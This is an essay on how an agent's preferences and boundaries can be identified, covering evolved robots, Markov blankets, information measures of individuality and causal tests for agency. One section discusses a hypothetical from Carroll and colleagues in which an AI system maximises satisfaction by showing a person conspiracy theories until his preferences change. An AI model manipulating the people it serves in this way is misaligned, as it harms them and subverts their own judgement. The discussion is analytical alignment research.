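Researchers can control a simulated agent's whole history, which makes it easier to see how surroundings form a preference. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) built a robot to show how a preference could both last and change without a component that stores it. They define a preference as the strength of an agent's commitment in carrying out a choice, measured by how well the choice withstands disturbances. This definition differs from a ranking of outcomes, but a robot that goes to light A rather than light B, wherever the lights are, behaves as if it ranked A above B.

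The robot has a round body, two motors, and separate sensors for two kinds of light. Ten artificial neurons, all connected to one another, control it. Four receive signals from the sensors and two drive the motors. Each of the remaining four has two stable, or *homeostatic*, ranges of activity: on a scale from 0 to 1, these run from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.85. While a neuron's activity stays in either range, its incoming connections don't change. Outside them, the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ changes at the rate

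$$\Delta w_{ji}=\eta_{ji}\,z_i\,p(z_j),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activities of the two neurons and $\eta_{ji}$ is a learning rate. The function $p$ is zero inside the stable ranges, and outside them its sign is such that the change pushes neuron $j$ back towards one of them.

Iizuka and Di Paolo matched one range of each internal neuron to light A and the other to light B. The upper range matched A in half of the neurons and B in the other half. They evolved the controllers in a population of 60 robots, which scored points for approaching the right light, staying near it, and keeping their neurons in the matching ranges. A robot saw either one light or both, and when it saw both, it had to ignore the one that blinked.

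They took one successful robot and showed it 100 pairs of steady lights, so that nothing indicated which to approach. After some initial wandering, it went to one light in each pair and changed its preference only four times. When they froze its connections after the 20th or the 50th pair, it spent the rest of the run going to the light it had preferred at that point.

The robot's preference could also persist when its surroundings changed. If the lights swapped places early in its approach to A, it turned and followed A. If they swapped when it was already close, the strong signal from B drew it to B instead. In another test, A vanished and B stayed where it was. For most timings of A's disappearance, the robot didn't go to B, although it had evolved to approach any light that appeared alone. It was close enough to sense a light there, because it found A when A appeared in B's place.

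Steadier surroundings made the preference last longer. With lights in random positions, the robot changed its preference an average of 1.16 times per 100 pairs. When each new pair appeared at the same angles to its body, the average fell to 0.25. When the lights never moved, it fell to 0.039 over the same length of time.

Iizuka and Di Paolo also restored the robot to its condition at several points in the original run and tested it with the lights at many different angles. After 20 pairs it went to B in almost every arrangement, and after 50 it went to A in almost every one. After 25 or 95 pairs, its choice depended on where the lights were. A robot in this open condition can still head for one light as directly as a committed robot does, so an observer might have to move the lights to tell the two apart.

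They conclude that a preference "is not located anywhere in the agent's cognitive architecture". The preference constrains the robot's behaviour, and the behaviour shapes the preference. The experiments support part of this claim. No single component held a value meaning "prefers A", and the robot's encounters with the lights helped determine which one it preferred.

But the experiments also give a reason to locate the preference inside the robot. Restoring its internal condition after the 50th pair restored its preference for A in nearly every arrangement of lights. At that point, the robot's connections and neural activity together determined its choice, and the immediate surroundings mattered little. Its neural activity also indicated which light it preferred, because Iizuka and Di Paolo had selected robots whose activity matched their preference. The surroundings can help form a preference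 and later overturn it without being part of it.

A single robot can show that this kind of preference is possible, but not that it is common. Iizuka and Di Paolo found such robots hard to evolve, and this one's neurons matched light B less reliably than light A. The researchers hadn't yet compared its controller with simpler ones whose connections never change. They also acknowledge that imposing the two stable ranges limits the robot's autonomy, since it could switch between goals they had provided but couldn't create its own.

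### Keeping the judge apart from the world

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI system whose actions may change what a person wants. From the system's side, the person is part of the environment. Their model divides that environment into the state of the world, $s$, and the person's *cognitive state*, $\theta$, which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events. When the system takes action $a$, the two change together with probability

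$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Unlike the rest of the environment, the cognitive state $\theta$ also determines a reward function, $R_\theta$. This function assigns a value to any event, including events that happen when the person is in a different state. A sailor who has never eaten lotus can therefore judge a future in which he eats it happily every day.

In their main example, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. In his original state, Bob gives 10 points to each day he is left alone and −100 to each day of conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives −100 to each day he is left alone and 100 to each day of conspiracy theories. The totals over three days depend on whether the original Bob or the believer scores them.

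| Who judges the three days | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction day by day will make him a believer, because two good days after he converts outweigh one bad day before. Always deferring to the original Bob isn't safe either, because if he had been a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one even if he later realised he was wrong.

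Carroll and colleagues then tell another story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge but is glad of it after exercising. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the other system to convert Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical, so even complete knowledge of how someone's preferences change may not determine which preferences should count.

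They compare eight rules and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most careful rule allows the system to act only if every possible later version of the person would like the result at least as well as inaction. This would stop anyone giving the sailors lotus, because the men who set out from the ships would object, but once they had eaten it, the rule would also stop Odysseus dragging them away, because they would object to leaving. Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how a system may change people, partly by requiring that the changed person endorse what happened. The lotus-eaters would easily meet that condition, so it needs the protections against manipulation that Kanwal and Tran also call for.

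A theorem in Carroll and colleagues' appendix also bears on Stigler and Becker's proposal. It shows that once someone has decided which versions of a person count, a single fixed reward function can reproduce every verdict if the state of the world includes the person's whole history. Music capital is a compact record of the relevant part of that history. A theory with fixed tastes can therefore treat a change in preference as a change in experience, which is partly why we can't tell from hours of listening whether a person's tastes have changed.

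Modelers also choose where to draw the line between $\theta$ and $s$. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ include beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want can't separate them reliably. Kanwal and Tran give beliefs a separate variable. In Homer, the lotus makes the men who eat it forget about going home. Kanwal and Tran's model can record this as a change of belief if the men no longer remember Ithaca, or as a change of preference if they remember it but don't care. In Carroll and colleagues' model, both are changes in $\theta$.

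Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person's evaluations develop when the system acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. The comparison is easy for the lotus-eaters, because their shipmates never ate the lotus and still wanted to go home. It is harder for someone who has lived in one place since birth, because there is no obvious uninfluenced version of that person to compare them with.

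## Can statistics show where the agent ends?

Carroll and colleagues set the boundary between a person and the rest of the world by hand. Other researchers hope to find it in data, by recording many variables over time and looking for a group that the rest of the world affects only through a few intermediate variables. An agent that has lived in one place for years provides plenty of data, but its long interaction with the place also makes the boundary harder to find.

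### Markov blankets

Suppose that Odysseus is below deck and can't see the sky. The wind blows from the west on half of all days and from the east on the others. A lookout calls down its direction and is right 90 per cent of the time, and Odysseus hears the call correctly 90 per cent of the time. What he hears matches the wind on 82 per cent of days. But to someone who knows what the lookout called, the wind reveals nothing more about what Odysseus heard. When the call is "west",

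$$P(\text{wind west, hears west}\mid\text{call west})=0.9\times0.9=0.81,$$

which is just the product of the two separate probabilities. The call is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside.

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for networks in which arrows link variables that depend directly on each other. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains such networks with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" consists of its direct causes (burglar and cat), its direct effect (the alarm) and the other direct cause of that effect (the surge). The surge is included because learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely once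 we know that the alarm rang. A phone call from a neighbour who heard the alarm is not included, because it tells us nothing more about movement if we already know whether the alarm rang.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use Markov blankets as the boundaries of living things. Their *free energy principle* describes every self-organising system as minimising a quantity that measures, roughly, how badly the system's model predicts what it senses. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* writes $\mu$ for the states inside the system, $\eta$ for those outside and $b$ for the blanket, and requires that

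$$p(\eta,\mu\mid b)=p(\eta\mid b)\,p(\mu\mid b).$$

The blanket contains *sensory* states, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active* states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a brain, these are the sense receptors and the muscles. *Multiscale integration* treats a cell's membrane as its blanket and adds that the cell must keep maintaining it or dissolve into its surroundings.

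In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Andrew Critch similarly complains that most theories of rational agents leave out the fact that living systems need and maintain boundaries. He defines a boundary as a membrane in a broad sense, a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. Skin is a physical example, and a captain's habit of listening only to his lookout might count as a cognitive one. Critch also holds that such a boundary isn't entirely a matter of the system's own judgement.

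However, finding a Markov blanket doesn't settle where the agent ends, because there can be several. Suppose the wind moves the sail, the sail pulls a rope, the rope pulls Odysseus's hand, and the hand alerts him. If each link depends only on the one before, then the sail, the rope and the hand are each a blanket. The rope is inside the system if we choose the sail as the boundary, but outside if we choose the hand. The data fit both choices equally well.

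*From cognitivism to autopoiesis* accepts this and describes an organism as an almost endless series of blankets within blankets, whose limits are "relative and variable". There are also many possible boundaries to test. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts $2^n-2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into a system and an environment, or 1,022 for ten variables and over a billion for thirty.

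### Is a blanket a boundary in the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two ideas that they argue Friston's followers have confused. They call the original idea a *Pearl blanket*, which is a property of a model that helps a scientist reason with it. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. For example, a burglar, a cat, an alarm and a power surge together are the Pearl blanket of the movement in a hallway, but they don't form a wall around it.

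In a preprint of the article, Bruineberg and colleagues present this as a dilemma. Researchers can keep the original definition, which is harmless but settles no philosophical question, or add assumptions about how the model corresponds to reality. If they add assumptions, their philosophical conclusions depend mostly on those assumptions, which the success of Pearl's mathematics doesn't support.

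Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a tool. But they think it is a mistake to divide the tool sharply from the real boundary, because there is a continuum of interpretations between them. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more pessimistic than Bruineberg and colleagues. It argues that neither kind of blanket is suited to the dispute about Otto's notebook, which is over whether a mind is confined to what is inside a person.

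The lookout's call supports a position between the two extremes. If an observer doesn't record the call, the blanket disappears from her model although nothing on the ship has changed, so whether she finds a blanket depends partly on which variables she chooses. Once she records the call, she can check whether the wind still helps to predict what Odysseus hears. She may find that it does, which would mean she hasn't found a blanket. If she does find one, she has learned something about the ship, but she hasn't shown that Odysseus ends at the blanket.

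### How well a system predicts itself

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for biological individuals without assuming that they have membranes, so that their method could also recognise an ant colony or a mat of microbes. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its past into its future, and that it can do this to varying degrees.

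They measure information in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss is one bit. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the reduction for someone who already knows $Z$. Let $S$ be the present state of the system, $E$ the present state of its environment, and $S'$ the system's next state. The information that $S$ and $E$ together give about $S'$ can be divided in two ways:

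$$\begin{aligned}I(S';S,E)&=I(S';S)+I(S';E\mid S)\\&=I(S';E)+I(S';S\mid E).\end{aligned}$$

The first line assigns to the system everything that its own state predicts and leaves the remainder to the environment. Krakauer and colleagues call $I(S';S)$ *organismal individuality* and $I(S';E\mid S)$ *environmental determination*. The second line starts with the environment's share, $I(S';E)$, which they don't name. They call the remainder, $I(S';S\mid E)$, *colonial individuality* and associate it with microbes that depend on continual interaction with their surroundings.

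When environmental determination is zero, the system is *informationally closed*, meaning that whatever the environment will do to it can be predicted from the system's own state. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the environment may still affect such a system.

A system driven by a steady environment can look mostly self-governing. Krakauer and colleagues simulated a system and an environment with two states each, and found that a system strongly coupled to an environment with a memory could score high on organismal individuality. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the system has no memory and simply copies the environment's last state, while the environment keeps its state with probability 0.982, as in their simulation. Organismal individuality is then 0.87 bits and environmental determination is only 0.13 bits. If the environment changes at random instead, the same system has an organismal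 individuality of 0 bits and an environmental determination of 1 bit.

Krakauer and colleagues describe the steady case as one where the system has internalised information that used to flow in from outside. That may be right for an organism that has adapted to its home. But the copier would take on any new pattern in its environment, so a high score doesn't show that a system would keep its pattern elsewhere.

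The measures are also biased towards large systems, because moving variables from the environment into the system never lowers organismal or colonial individuality. Odysseus with his crew scores at least as high as Odysseus alone, and adding the ship and the sea can't lower the score. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't locate precise boundaries unless someone also sets a penalty for size.

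*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter definition, in which a group of species counts as an individual only if its state predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and adding anything to the group makes the prediction worse. The group's environment is represented by a single number, the total population of all other species. The paper warns against confusing this informational boundary with the natural environment, which includes physical conditions that its model omits.

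*Community First Theory* applies related measures to *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, as its cells divide and form a small community. Early on, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. Around the eight-cell stage, 27 per cent were still correlated with their siblings, but their own states were enough to predict what they did next. The paper calls these cells effectively self-determined. Krakauer and colleagues' warning applies to this claim because it is about prediction, and a cell's own state may already reflect its siblings' influence.

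### The same coin in two places

Suppose Inga, whose memory is good, starts to keep a notebook like Otto's. Each evening she tosses a fair coin to decide which of two museums to visit the next day. She memorizes the result ($S$) and writes it down ($E$), never making a mistake in either. The next morning she has the right museum in mind ($S'$). She may have remembered it overnight, or she may have forgotten it and looked in the notebook.

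Her memory in the evening predicts the morning perfectly, so $I(S';S)=1$. Given that memory, the notebook adds no information, so $I(S';E\mid S)=0$. The first decomposition therefore assigns the whole bit to Inga. But the notebook also predicts the morning perfectly, so $I(S';E)=1$ and $I(S';S\mid E)=0$, and the second decomposition assigns the whole bit to her surroundings. Both calculations are correct. The table compares this case with three in which $S$ and $E$ are separate coins.

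| How the coins are related, and what $S'$ does | $I(S';S)$ | $I(S';E\mid S)$ | $I(S';E)$ | $I(S';S\mid E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coins, $S'$ copies $S$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate coins, $S'$ copies $E$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same coin, $S'$ copies either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate coins, $S'$ records whether they differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two decompositions agree about where the bit came from when the coins are separate and $S'$ copies one of them. They disagree when $S$ and $E$ always match, and also in the last row, where neither coin alone helps predict $S'$ but the two together determine it.

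Krakauer and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by dividing the information into four parts: one unique to the system, one unique to the environment, one *shared* because either source would provide it, and one *complementary* because it takes both. Inga's bit is entirely shared, and the bit in the last row is entirely complementary. Researchers still disagree about how to define the four parts in general. Even where the definition is clear, calling Inga's bit shared is accurate but doesn't show whether she looked in the notebook.

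As with the commuter, watching Inga for longer doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same thing every morning. A longer record would give a better estimate of how often the coin lands heads, but that isn't in question.

If Inga's memory and notebook sometimes differ by accident, the observer can learn from the days when they do. If they differ on one day in a hundred, ten years would provide about 36 such days. If they differ on one day in ten thousand, there is a 69 per cent chance that ten years would provide none. A long shared history makes these accidents rarer if Inga corrects the notebook whenever she notices a mistake in it and also uses it to correct her memory.

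*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proves a more general version of this limit. An AI system wrote the preprint's text and proofs, but the relevant construction is simple enough to check by hand. It uses *cellular automata*, which are grids of cells that all change according to one rule. Each cell in a row holds two bits. The first bits form the same pattern in two places, and the second bits are all zero. One rule leaves every cell unchanged. Another keeps the first bits in place and moves each second bit one cell to the right at every step.

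Because all the second bits are zero, an observer sees the same motionless row forever under both rules. Any statistic computed from the recording alone therefore has the same value in both worlds, however long the recording. But a change to the second bits at the left-hand pattern would eventually reach the right-hand pattern only under the second rule. To tell the worlds apart, an observer would have to disturb one of the patterns.

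### Searching for agents in unlabelled data

Even without an experiment, a program can look for agents in a recording whose variables have no labels. It can drop variables that hardly ever change and group the rest by their mutual information. It can then test whether each group has a blanket by measuring the *leak*,

$$I(\text{inside}';\text{outside}\mid\text{inside},\text{blanket}),$$

which is the information that the outside gives about the next state of the inside beyond what the inside and the blanket already give. If the leak exceeds some small limit $\epsilon$, the program tries again with fewer and larger groups. When the groups pass, it sorts each one's variables into sensory, active and internal.

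Such a search tends to merge agents that interact closely or share resources, because each helps to predict the other. A crew that has rowed together for ten years could be identified as one agent, perhaps with Odysseus included. The search also has trouble with variables that seldom change, because the recording contains few examples of their effects. A person's most important choices are often this rare, such as Odysseus's departure from Calypso's island, which happens only once.

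Separate devices can look like one agent without interacting. If ten identical heaters in ten houses respond in the same way to the same weather, knowing the state of one reveals the state of all the others, and the program puts them in one group. The blanket test then accepts the group, because the temperature readings explain everything the heaters do. The test could also have accepted each heater separately, so the finding of a single agent comes from the grouping step. Doubrovinski gives the general reason that no measure of contents can tell exact copies apart, since their contents are the same. The copies still differ in that a disturbance to one need not reach the other.

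A moving agent adds a difficulty, because the variables that make it up keep changing. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* sets three conditions for any general definition of the *entities* that might be agents. Roughly, these are compositionality (an entity can have many parts spread over space and time), degree of freedom traversal (it can occupy different variables at different times) and counterfactual variation (one possible history can contain entities that another lacks). A fixed list of variables labelled "agent" fails these conditions. For example, if the list consists of the planks and ropes of one ship, it no longer picks out Odysseus when he changes ships.

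Many methods look for structures at each moment separately and then have to match them up over time. This usually works, but after two similar structures collide, it may be unclear which is which. The thesis notes that Friston's blankets, as then formulated, had this problem. It proposes looking for patterns that extend over time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, suppose a raised sail in the morning and a ship at sea in the afternoon each occur on 40 per cent of days, and both occur on 30 per cent. If they were independent, both would occur on only 16 per cent of days. The pattern is therefore about 1.9 times as probable as it would be if they were independent, which gives it a score of 0.9 bits on a logarithmic scale. A larger pattern can be divided in many ways, and its score is the lowest that any division gives.

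This score measures how well something holds together, not whether it wants anything. The thesis points out that soap bubbles have the same property, and it leaves the definition of goals to later work. Calculating the score for large systems is also impractical without considerable approximation. After long coupling, the score may even be higher for the wrong boundary for our purpose. If this cook works in a kitchen, the small pan is more likely to hang beside the stove, and vice versa, so the pattern that holds together includes both the cook and the pan.

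### Boundaries that grow

An agent can also move its own boundary. When Odysseus first takes command, he corrects the rowers himself and watches the waves. After a few years, he has trained a boatswain to keep the stroke and a lookout to report the weather. He now gives a few orders, hears a few reports, and occasionally checks the work. The crew responds to small changes in the sea without him. The blanket between his decisions and the sea used to be his own eyes and hands, and it now includes other people.

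If we count whatever Odysseus has set up to serve his purposes as part of his body, his body has grown to the size of the ship. But the boatswain has purposes too, so the same rowers could be part of both men's bodies. A single statistical analysis of the whole ten years would mix the early arrangement with the later one, and might find that neither gives a good Markov blanket.

An observer can partly avoid the problem by looking at the distant results an agent influences. The air molecules that strike Odysseus's skin affect whether he reaches Ithaca only through a few summaries, such as the strength of the wind. His influence on his arrival also passes through a few summaries, such as the ship's position and heading. These stay much the same whether the observer draws the boundary at his hand, the rudder or the hull. The exact boundary matters less because each option connects the same agent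 to the same distant result.

This approach also excludes some trivial cases. We could describe a stone as wanting to do whatever it does, but its presence in a room makes hardly any difference to the rest of the room. A person who tidies makes an orderly room much more likely. The difference survives even though any preference about distant results can be rewritten as a preference about actions:

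$$u'(a)=\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid \text{action } a],$$

where $u(X)$ is the value of the distant result $X$. We can always restate Odysseus's wish to reach Ithaca as a set of values for rudder movements. We can't always do the reverse, since most sets of values for rudder movements don't correspond to any destination.

The approach can miss preferences. The man who enjoys steering west for its own sake isn't trying to bring about anything distant. An incompetent sailor may want to reach Ithaca but end up somewhere different every time. The observer also needs to know what would have happened without the agent, and has no such comparison if the agent hasn't left the house in ten years.

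### Worlds where no wall lasts

Every method so far looks for a boundary that holds at least for a while, but in some model worlds no boundary can hold permanently against everything outside it. This is true of cellular automata that physicists call *physically universal*, in which, for any region and any change to its contents, some arrangement of the surroundings would bring about that change. Our own universe may be physically universal too, although nobody has shown that it is.

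If it is, then a dualistic model, which assumes a fixed boundary, is false of any agent in it. The model may still be a good approximation. The arrangement needed to break through a particular wall might be extremely rare, and a wall that withstands ordinary weather for a thousand years is enough for most purposes. The objection therefore rules out boundaries that are both exact and permanent, but not ones that leak slowly or last for a long time.

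The rate at which a boundary leaks matters more when the agent stays in its surroundings for a long time. Suppose Odysseus comes up on deck one day in ten and feels the wind for himself. The lookout's call leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the wind, so the average leak around the call is 0.047 bits a day. A program with $\epsilon=0.05$ would accept the call as a blanket. If the winds on different days are independent, the leak adds up to about 170 bits in ten years. So a boundary that leaks very little each day can still let in enough information over a decade to change what the person inside it wants.

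Some boundaries last because something keeps repairing them. A wall that has one chance in a thousand of failing each day has less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten years if nobody mends it. If somebody always mends it the next day, it is down about one day in a thousand for as long as the repairs continue. The wall's persistence is then a regularity that the agent and its surroundings produce together.

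Doubrovinski explains why it is hard to build an example of this in a cellular automaton. If the membrane consists of cells in a particular state, a random disturbance that includes those cells will almost certainly open it. If the rule makes the membrane unchangeable, the boundary is obvious from the rule, and statistics add nothing. A useful example would need a membrane that can break and that the system repairs. Constructing one in which the statistics provably pick out exactly the enclosed region remains an open problem.

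## What is learned by moving the agent or changing its surroundings?

By disturbing a system, an observer can learn things that no recording of it would show. The simplest experiment is to push the system and see whether it still ends up in the same place. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses this test to define an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a much smaller set of target states, and still gets there if disturbed on the way.

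A team of builders passes the test. If someone takes down a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day and still finish the house. A program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess also passes, because it still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. A satellite fails because a push moves it into a new orbit, where it stays. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but it also fails, because a drop placed outside does not go back in.

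The observer doesn't need to know where the agent ends to use this test, since Flint treats the builders, their materials and the site as one system. For the same reason, the test doesn't show which part of the system has a goal, or whether any part does. A ball rolling into a valley passes, because it will come to rest at the bottom even if someone nudges it on the way. The ball rolls down because of its roundness and gravity, but the valley determines where it stops, so the same ball would stop somewhere else in another valley. If we called its resting place a goal, we would have to attribute that goal to the ball, gravity and the valley together.

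Odysseus's ship might return to its course because of his preferences or because of his surroundings. If a gust blows the ship south and it returns, he may have steered it back. But if a current runs between two sandbanks to Ithaca, a drifting log might return to its course too.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier halfway down, the ball would stop there without the robot, but the robot lifts it over. The system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance, and Flint treats this difference as one of degree. The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the top of the valley. Flint calls the possibility of redirecting the robot this way *retargetability*. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the ground to change the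 ball's destination.

Retargetability helps an observer look for a goal. If Odysseus hears that his family has moved to Pylos, he may sail there instead, though the news changes almost nothing physical on board. No message would redirect a floating log. But a false order to the helmsman might also send the ship to Pylos, so the place from which someone can redirect the ship may not be where the original wish came from. Flint thinks the question of which part of a system does the optimizing often has no answer. He compares it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

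### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Dovetail, a group that studies the foundations of agency, says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring about changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test for this, and defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

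Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves the way it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.7.$$

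If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenter now usually puts the cheese on the left, so that $q=0.1$, a mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the change will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that $p=0.25$, because setting off left is then more likely to take it to the right-hand square.

A causal graph of the example has an arrow from the mouse's choice, $D$, to its position, $X$, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each variable to describe how it depends on its causes. The mechanism $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice, and $\tilde{U}$ is the rule for placing the cheese. Since the mouse changes its decision rule when the slipperiness or the placement rule changes,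 the graph has arrows from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. These run in the opposite direction to the arrows from choice to position to cheese, because the decision rule depends on what the mouse's choices lead to.

An experimenter can find these arrows without knowing in advance that there is a mouse. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes the first, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second responds. The arrows show that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but not which of them it cares about for its own sake.

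The experimenter finds this out by cutting some of the connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese. The mouse's response to the cheese doesn't depend on anything further along, but it stops if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that represents this kind of response *terminal*. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one is an aim. Decisions and aims connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

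An experimenter could change the steering gear on Odysseus's ship so that pushing the tiller left turns the ship the other way. Odysseus would learn to push it right instead. The west wind would keep blowing in the same direction however the ship responded, so the procedure would not count the wind as an agent.

The procedure can miss someone who likes an action for its own sake. The man who enjoys steering west won't steer differently if Ithaca moves or the ship stops responding to the rudder. The graph won't show his steering as a decision unless the experimenter includes his enjoyment as a variable and can change what produces it.

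Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way. Only a decision's mechanism may receive a terminal arrow. The experimenter must be able to impose any rule connecting a variable to its causes. Finally, each agent's decisions and aims must form a connected group separate from every other agent's.

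This last assumption often fails when people live and work together. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a person and a robot assistant share a goal, and the procedure labels them as one agent. It would also merge Odysseus and his rowers if they all wanted to reach Ithaca. In another example, one agent's choice affects a second agent's payoff but not its own, and the procedure does not recognise the first as an agent.

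The result also depends on which variables the experimenter records. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer that will give correct readings. An experimenter who records the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct will identify the blueprint as a decision aimed at correct readings. If the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, they will identify the thermometer as the decision. If they leave out whether the readings are correct, they will identify the blueprint as a decision aimed only at producing that thermometer. Similarly, someone who records the rudder and the ship's arrival but not Odysseus could conclude that the rudder is making the decisions.

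### How long to wait for a habit to change

If someone reversed Odysseus's steering gear for one afternoon, he might push the tiller the wrong way the whole time. That would show that he has a habit, but not whether he also has a goal. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish a change to one episode from a lasting change that the agent can learn about. They measure the agent's response after its learning has settled, and note that an exact measurement would take infinitely many episodes.

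In practice, the observer has to stop at some point. Suppose that after the steering gear changes, a sailor with an old habit has a 1 per cent chance each day of abandoning it for good. The chance that he still has the habit after 30 days is

$$0.99^{30}\approx 0.74.$$

If the sailor hasn't adapted after a month, this favours the hypothesis that he has no goal by only about 1.4 to 1. After 300 days, the ratio is about 20 to 1. An observer who stops after a month will conclude that most sailors who have a goal but still follow old habits have no goal.

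Some things never adapt on their own. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. But if the designers had known the heater would do this, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which would behave differently only after more training.

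A crew that Odysseus has drilled for ten years may resemble the thermostat. If the harbour at Ithaca moves, the rowers may keep to the old route until he retrains them. An observer who waits a week will find that the crew don't adapt, but after a year will find that Odysseus and the crew, taken together, have adapted. The length of the experiment therefore affects where the observer draws the boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

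Waiting longer to observe an agent can make its original preferences harder to identify, because the new surroundings may change what it wants. If storms close the route to Ithaca for ten years, Odysseus may end up sailing happily to Pylos. He might have wanted any safe harbour all along, or he might have formed an adaptive preference, like Elster's fox, and come to want Pylos because he couldn't reach Ithaca. An observer who checks on him only after ten years can't tell which. The observer needs to see how he behaves both soon after the change and much later, and ideally to reopen the route and see whether he heads for Ithaca again.

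### Swapping captains and ships

To learn how much Odysseus and his ship each contribute to the ship's course, an observer could move Odysseus to another ship and put another captain on his. Suppose each ship keeps its own crew and rigging, and the observer measures the share of days each is on course for Ithaca.

| Captain | Odysseus's ship | Strange ship |
|---|---|---|
| Odysseus | 0.95 | 0.85 |
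| Stranger | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Odysseus on his own ship does 0.85 better than the stranger on the strange ship. To divide this difference between captain and ship, we can start with the stranger on the strange ship and change one at a time. Replacing the stranger with Odysseus first adds 0.75, and changing the ship then adds 0.10. Changing the ship first adds 0.50, and changing the captain then adds only 0.35. Odysseus therefore accounts for 88 or 41 per cent of the difference, depending on which we change first.

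Averaging the two orders gives 0.55 for the captain and 0.30 for the ship. Game theorists call this way of dividing a joint result the *Shapley value*. It is a reasonable convention, but other divisions are equally consistent with the four numbers. The captain's contribution depends on the ship, because either a determined captain or a well-trained crew can keep a ship on course most of the time, and having both adds little over having one.

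If the contributions simply added up, Odysseus on his own ship would be on course for

$$0.85+0.60-0.10=1.35$$

of all days, which is impossible. Using log-odds, as in the example of desire and wind, avoids impossible shares but doesn't remove the disagreement. The captain then adds 2.5 on Odysseus's ship and 3.9 on the strange one. Chance is an unlikely explanation. With a hundred independent days for each pairing, the two estimates of the captain's contribution, 0.35 and 0.75, differ by more than five standard errors.

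The experiment can still reveal things that observation couldn't. While Odysseus stays on his own ship, an observer sees only the 0.95, just as someone watching Inga sees only that her memory and notebook agree. Moving him to another ship shows that he can keep to the course without his own crew and rigging. Putting the stranger in his place shows that his ship stays on course fairly well without him.

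The experiment doesn't show where those abilities came from. The stranger may do better on Odysseus's ship because its crew have spent years learning the way to Ithaca from Odysseus. This counts as the ship's contribution, since the experiment measures what keeps the ship on course now. To trace that contribution back to Odysseus's earlier wishes, the observer would need to know who trained the crew.

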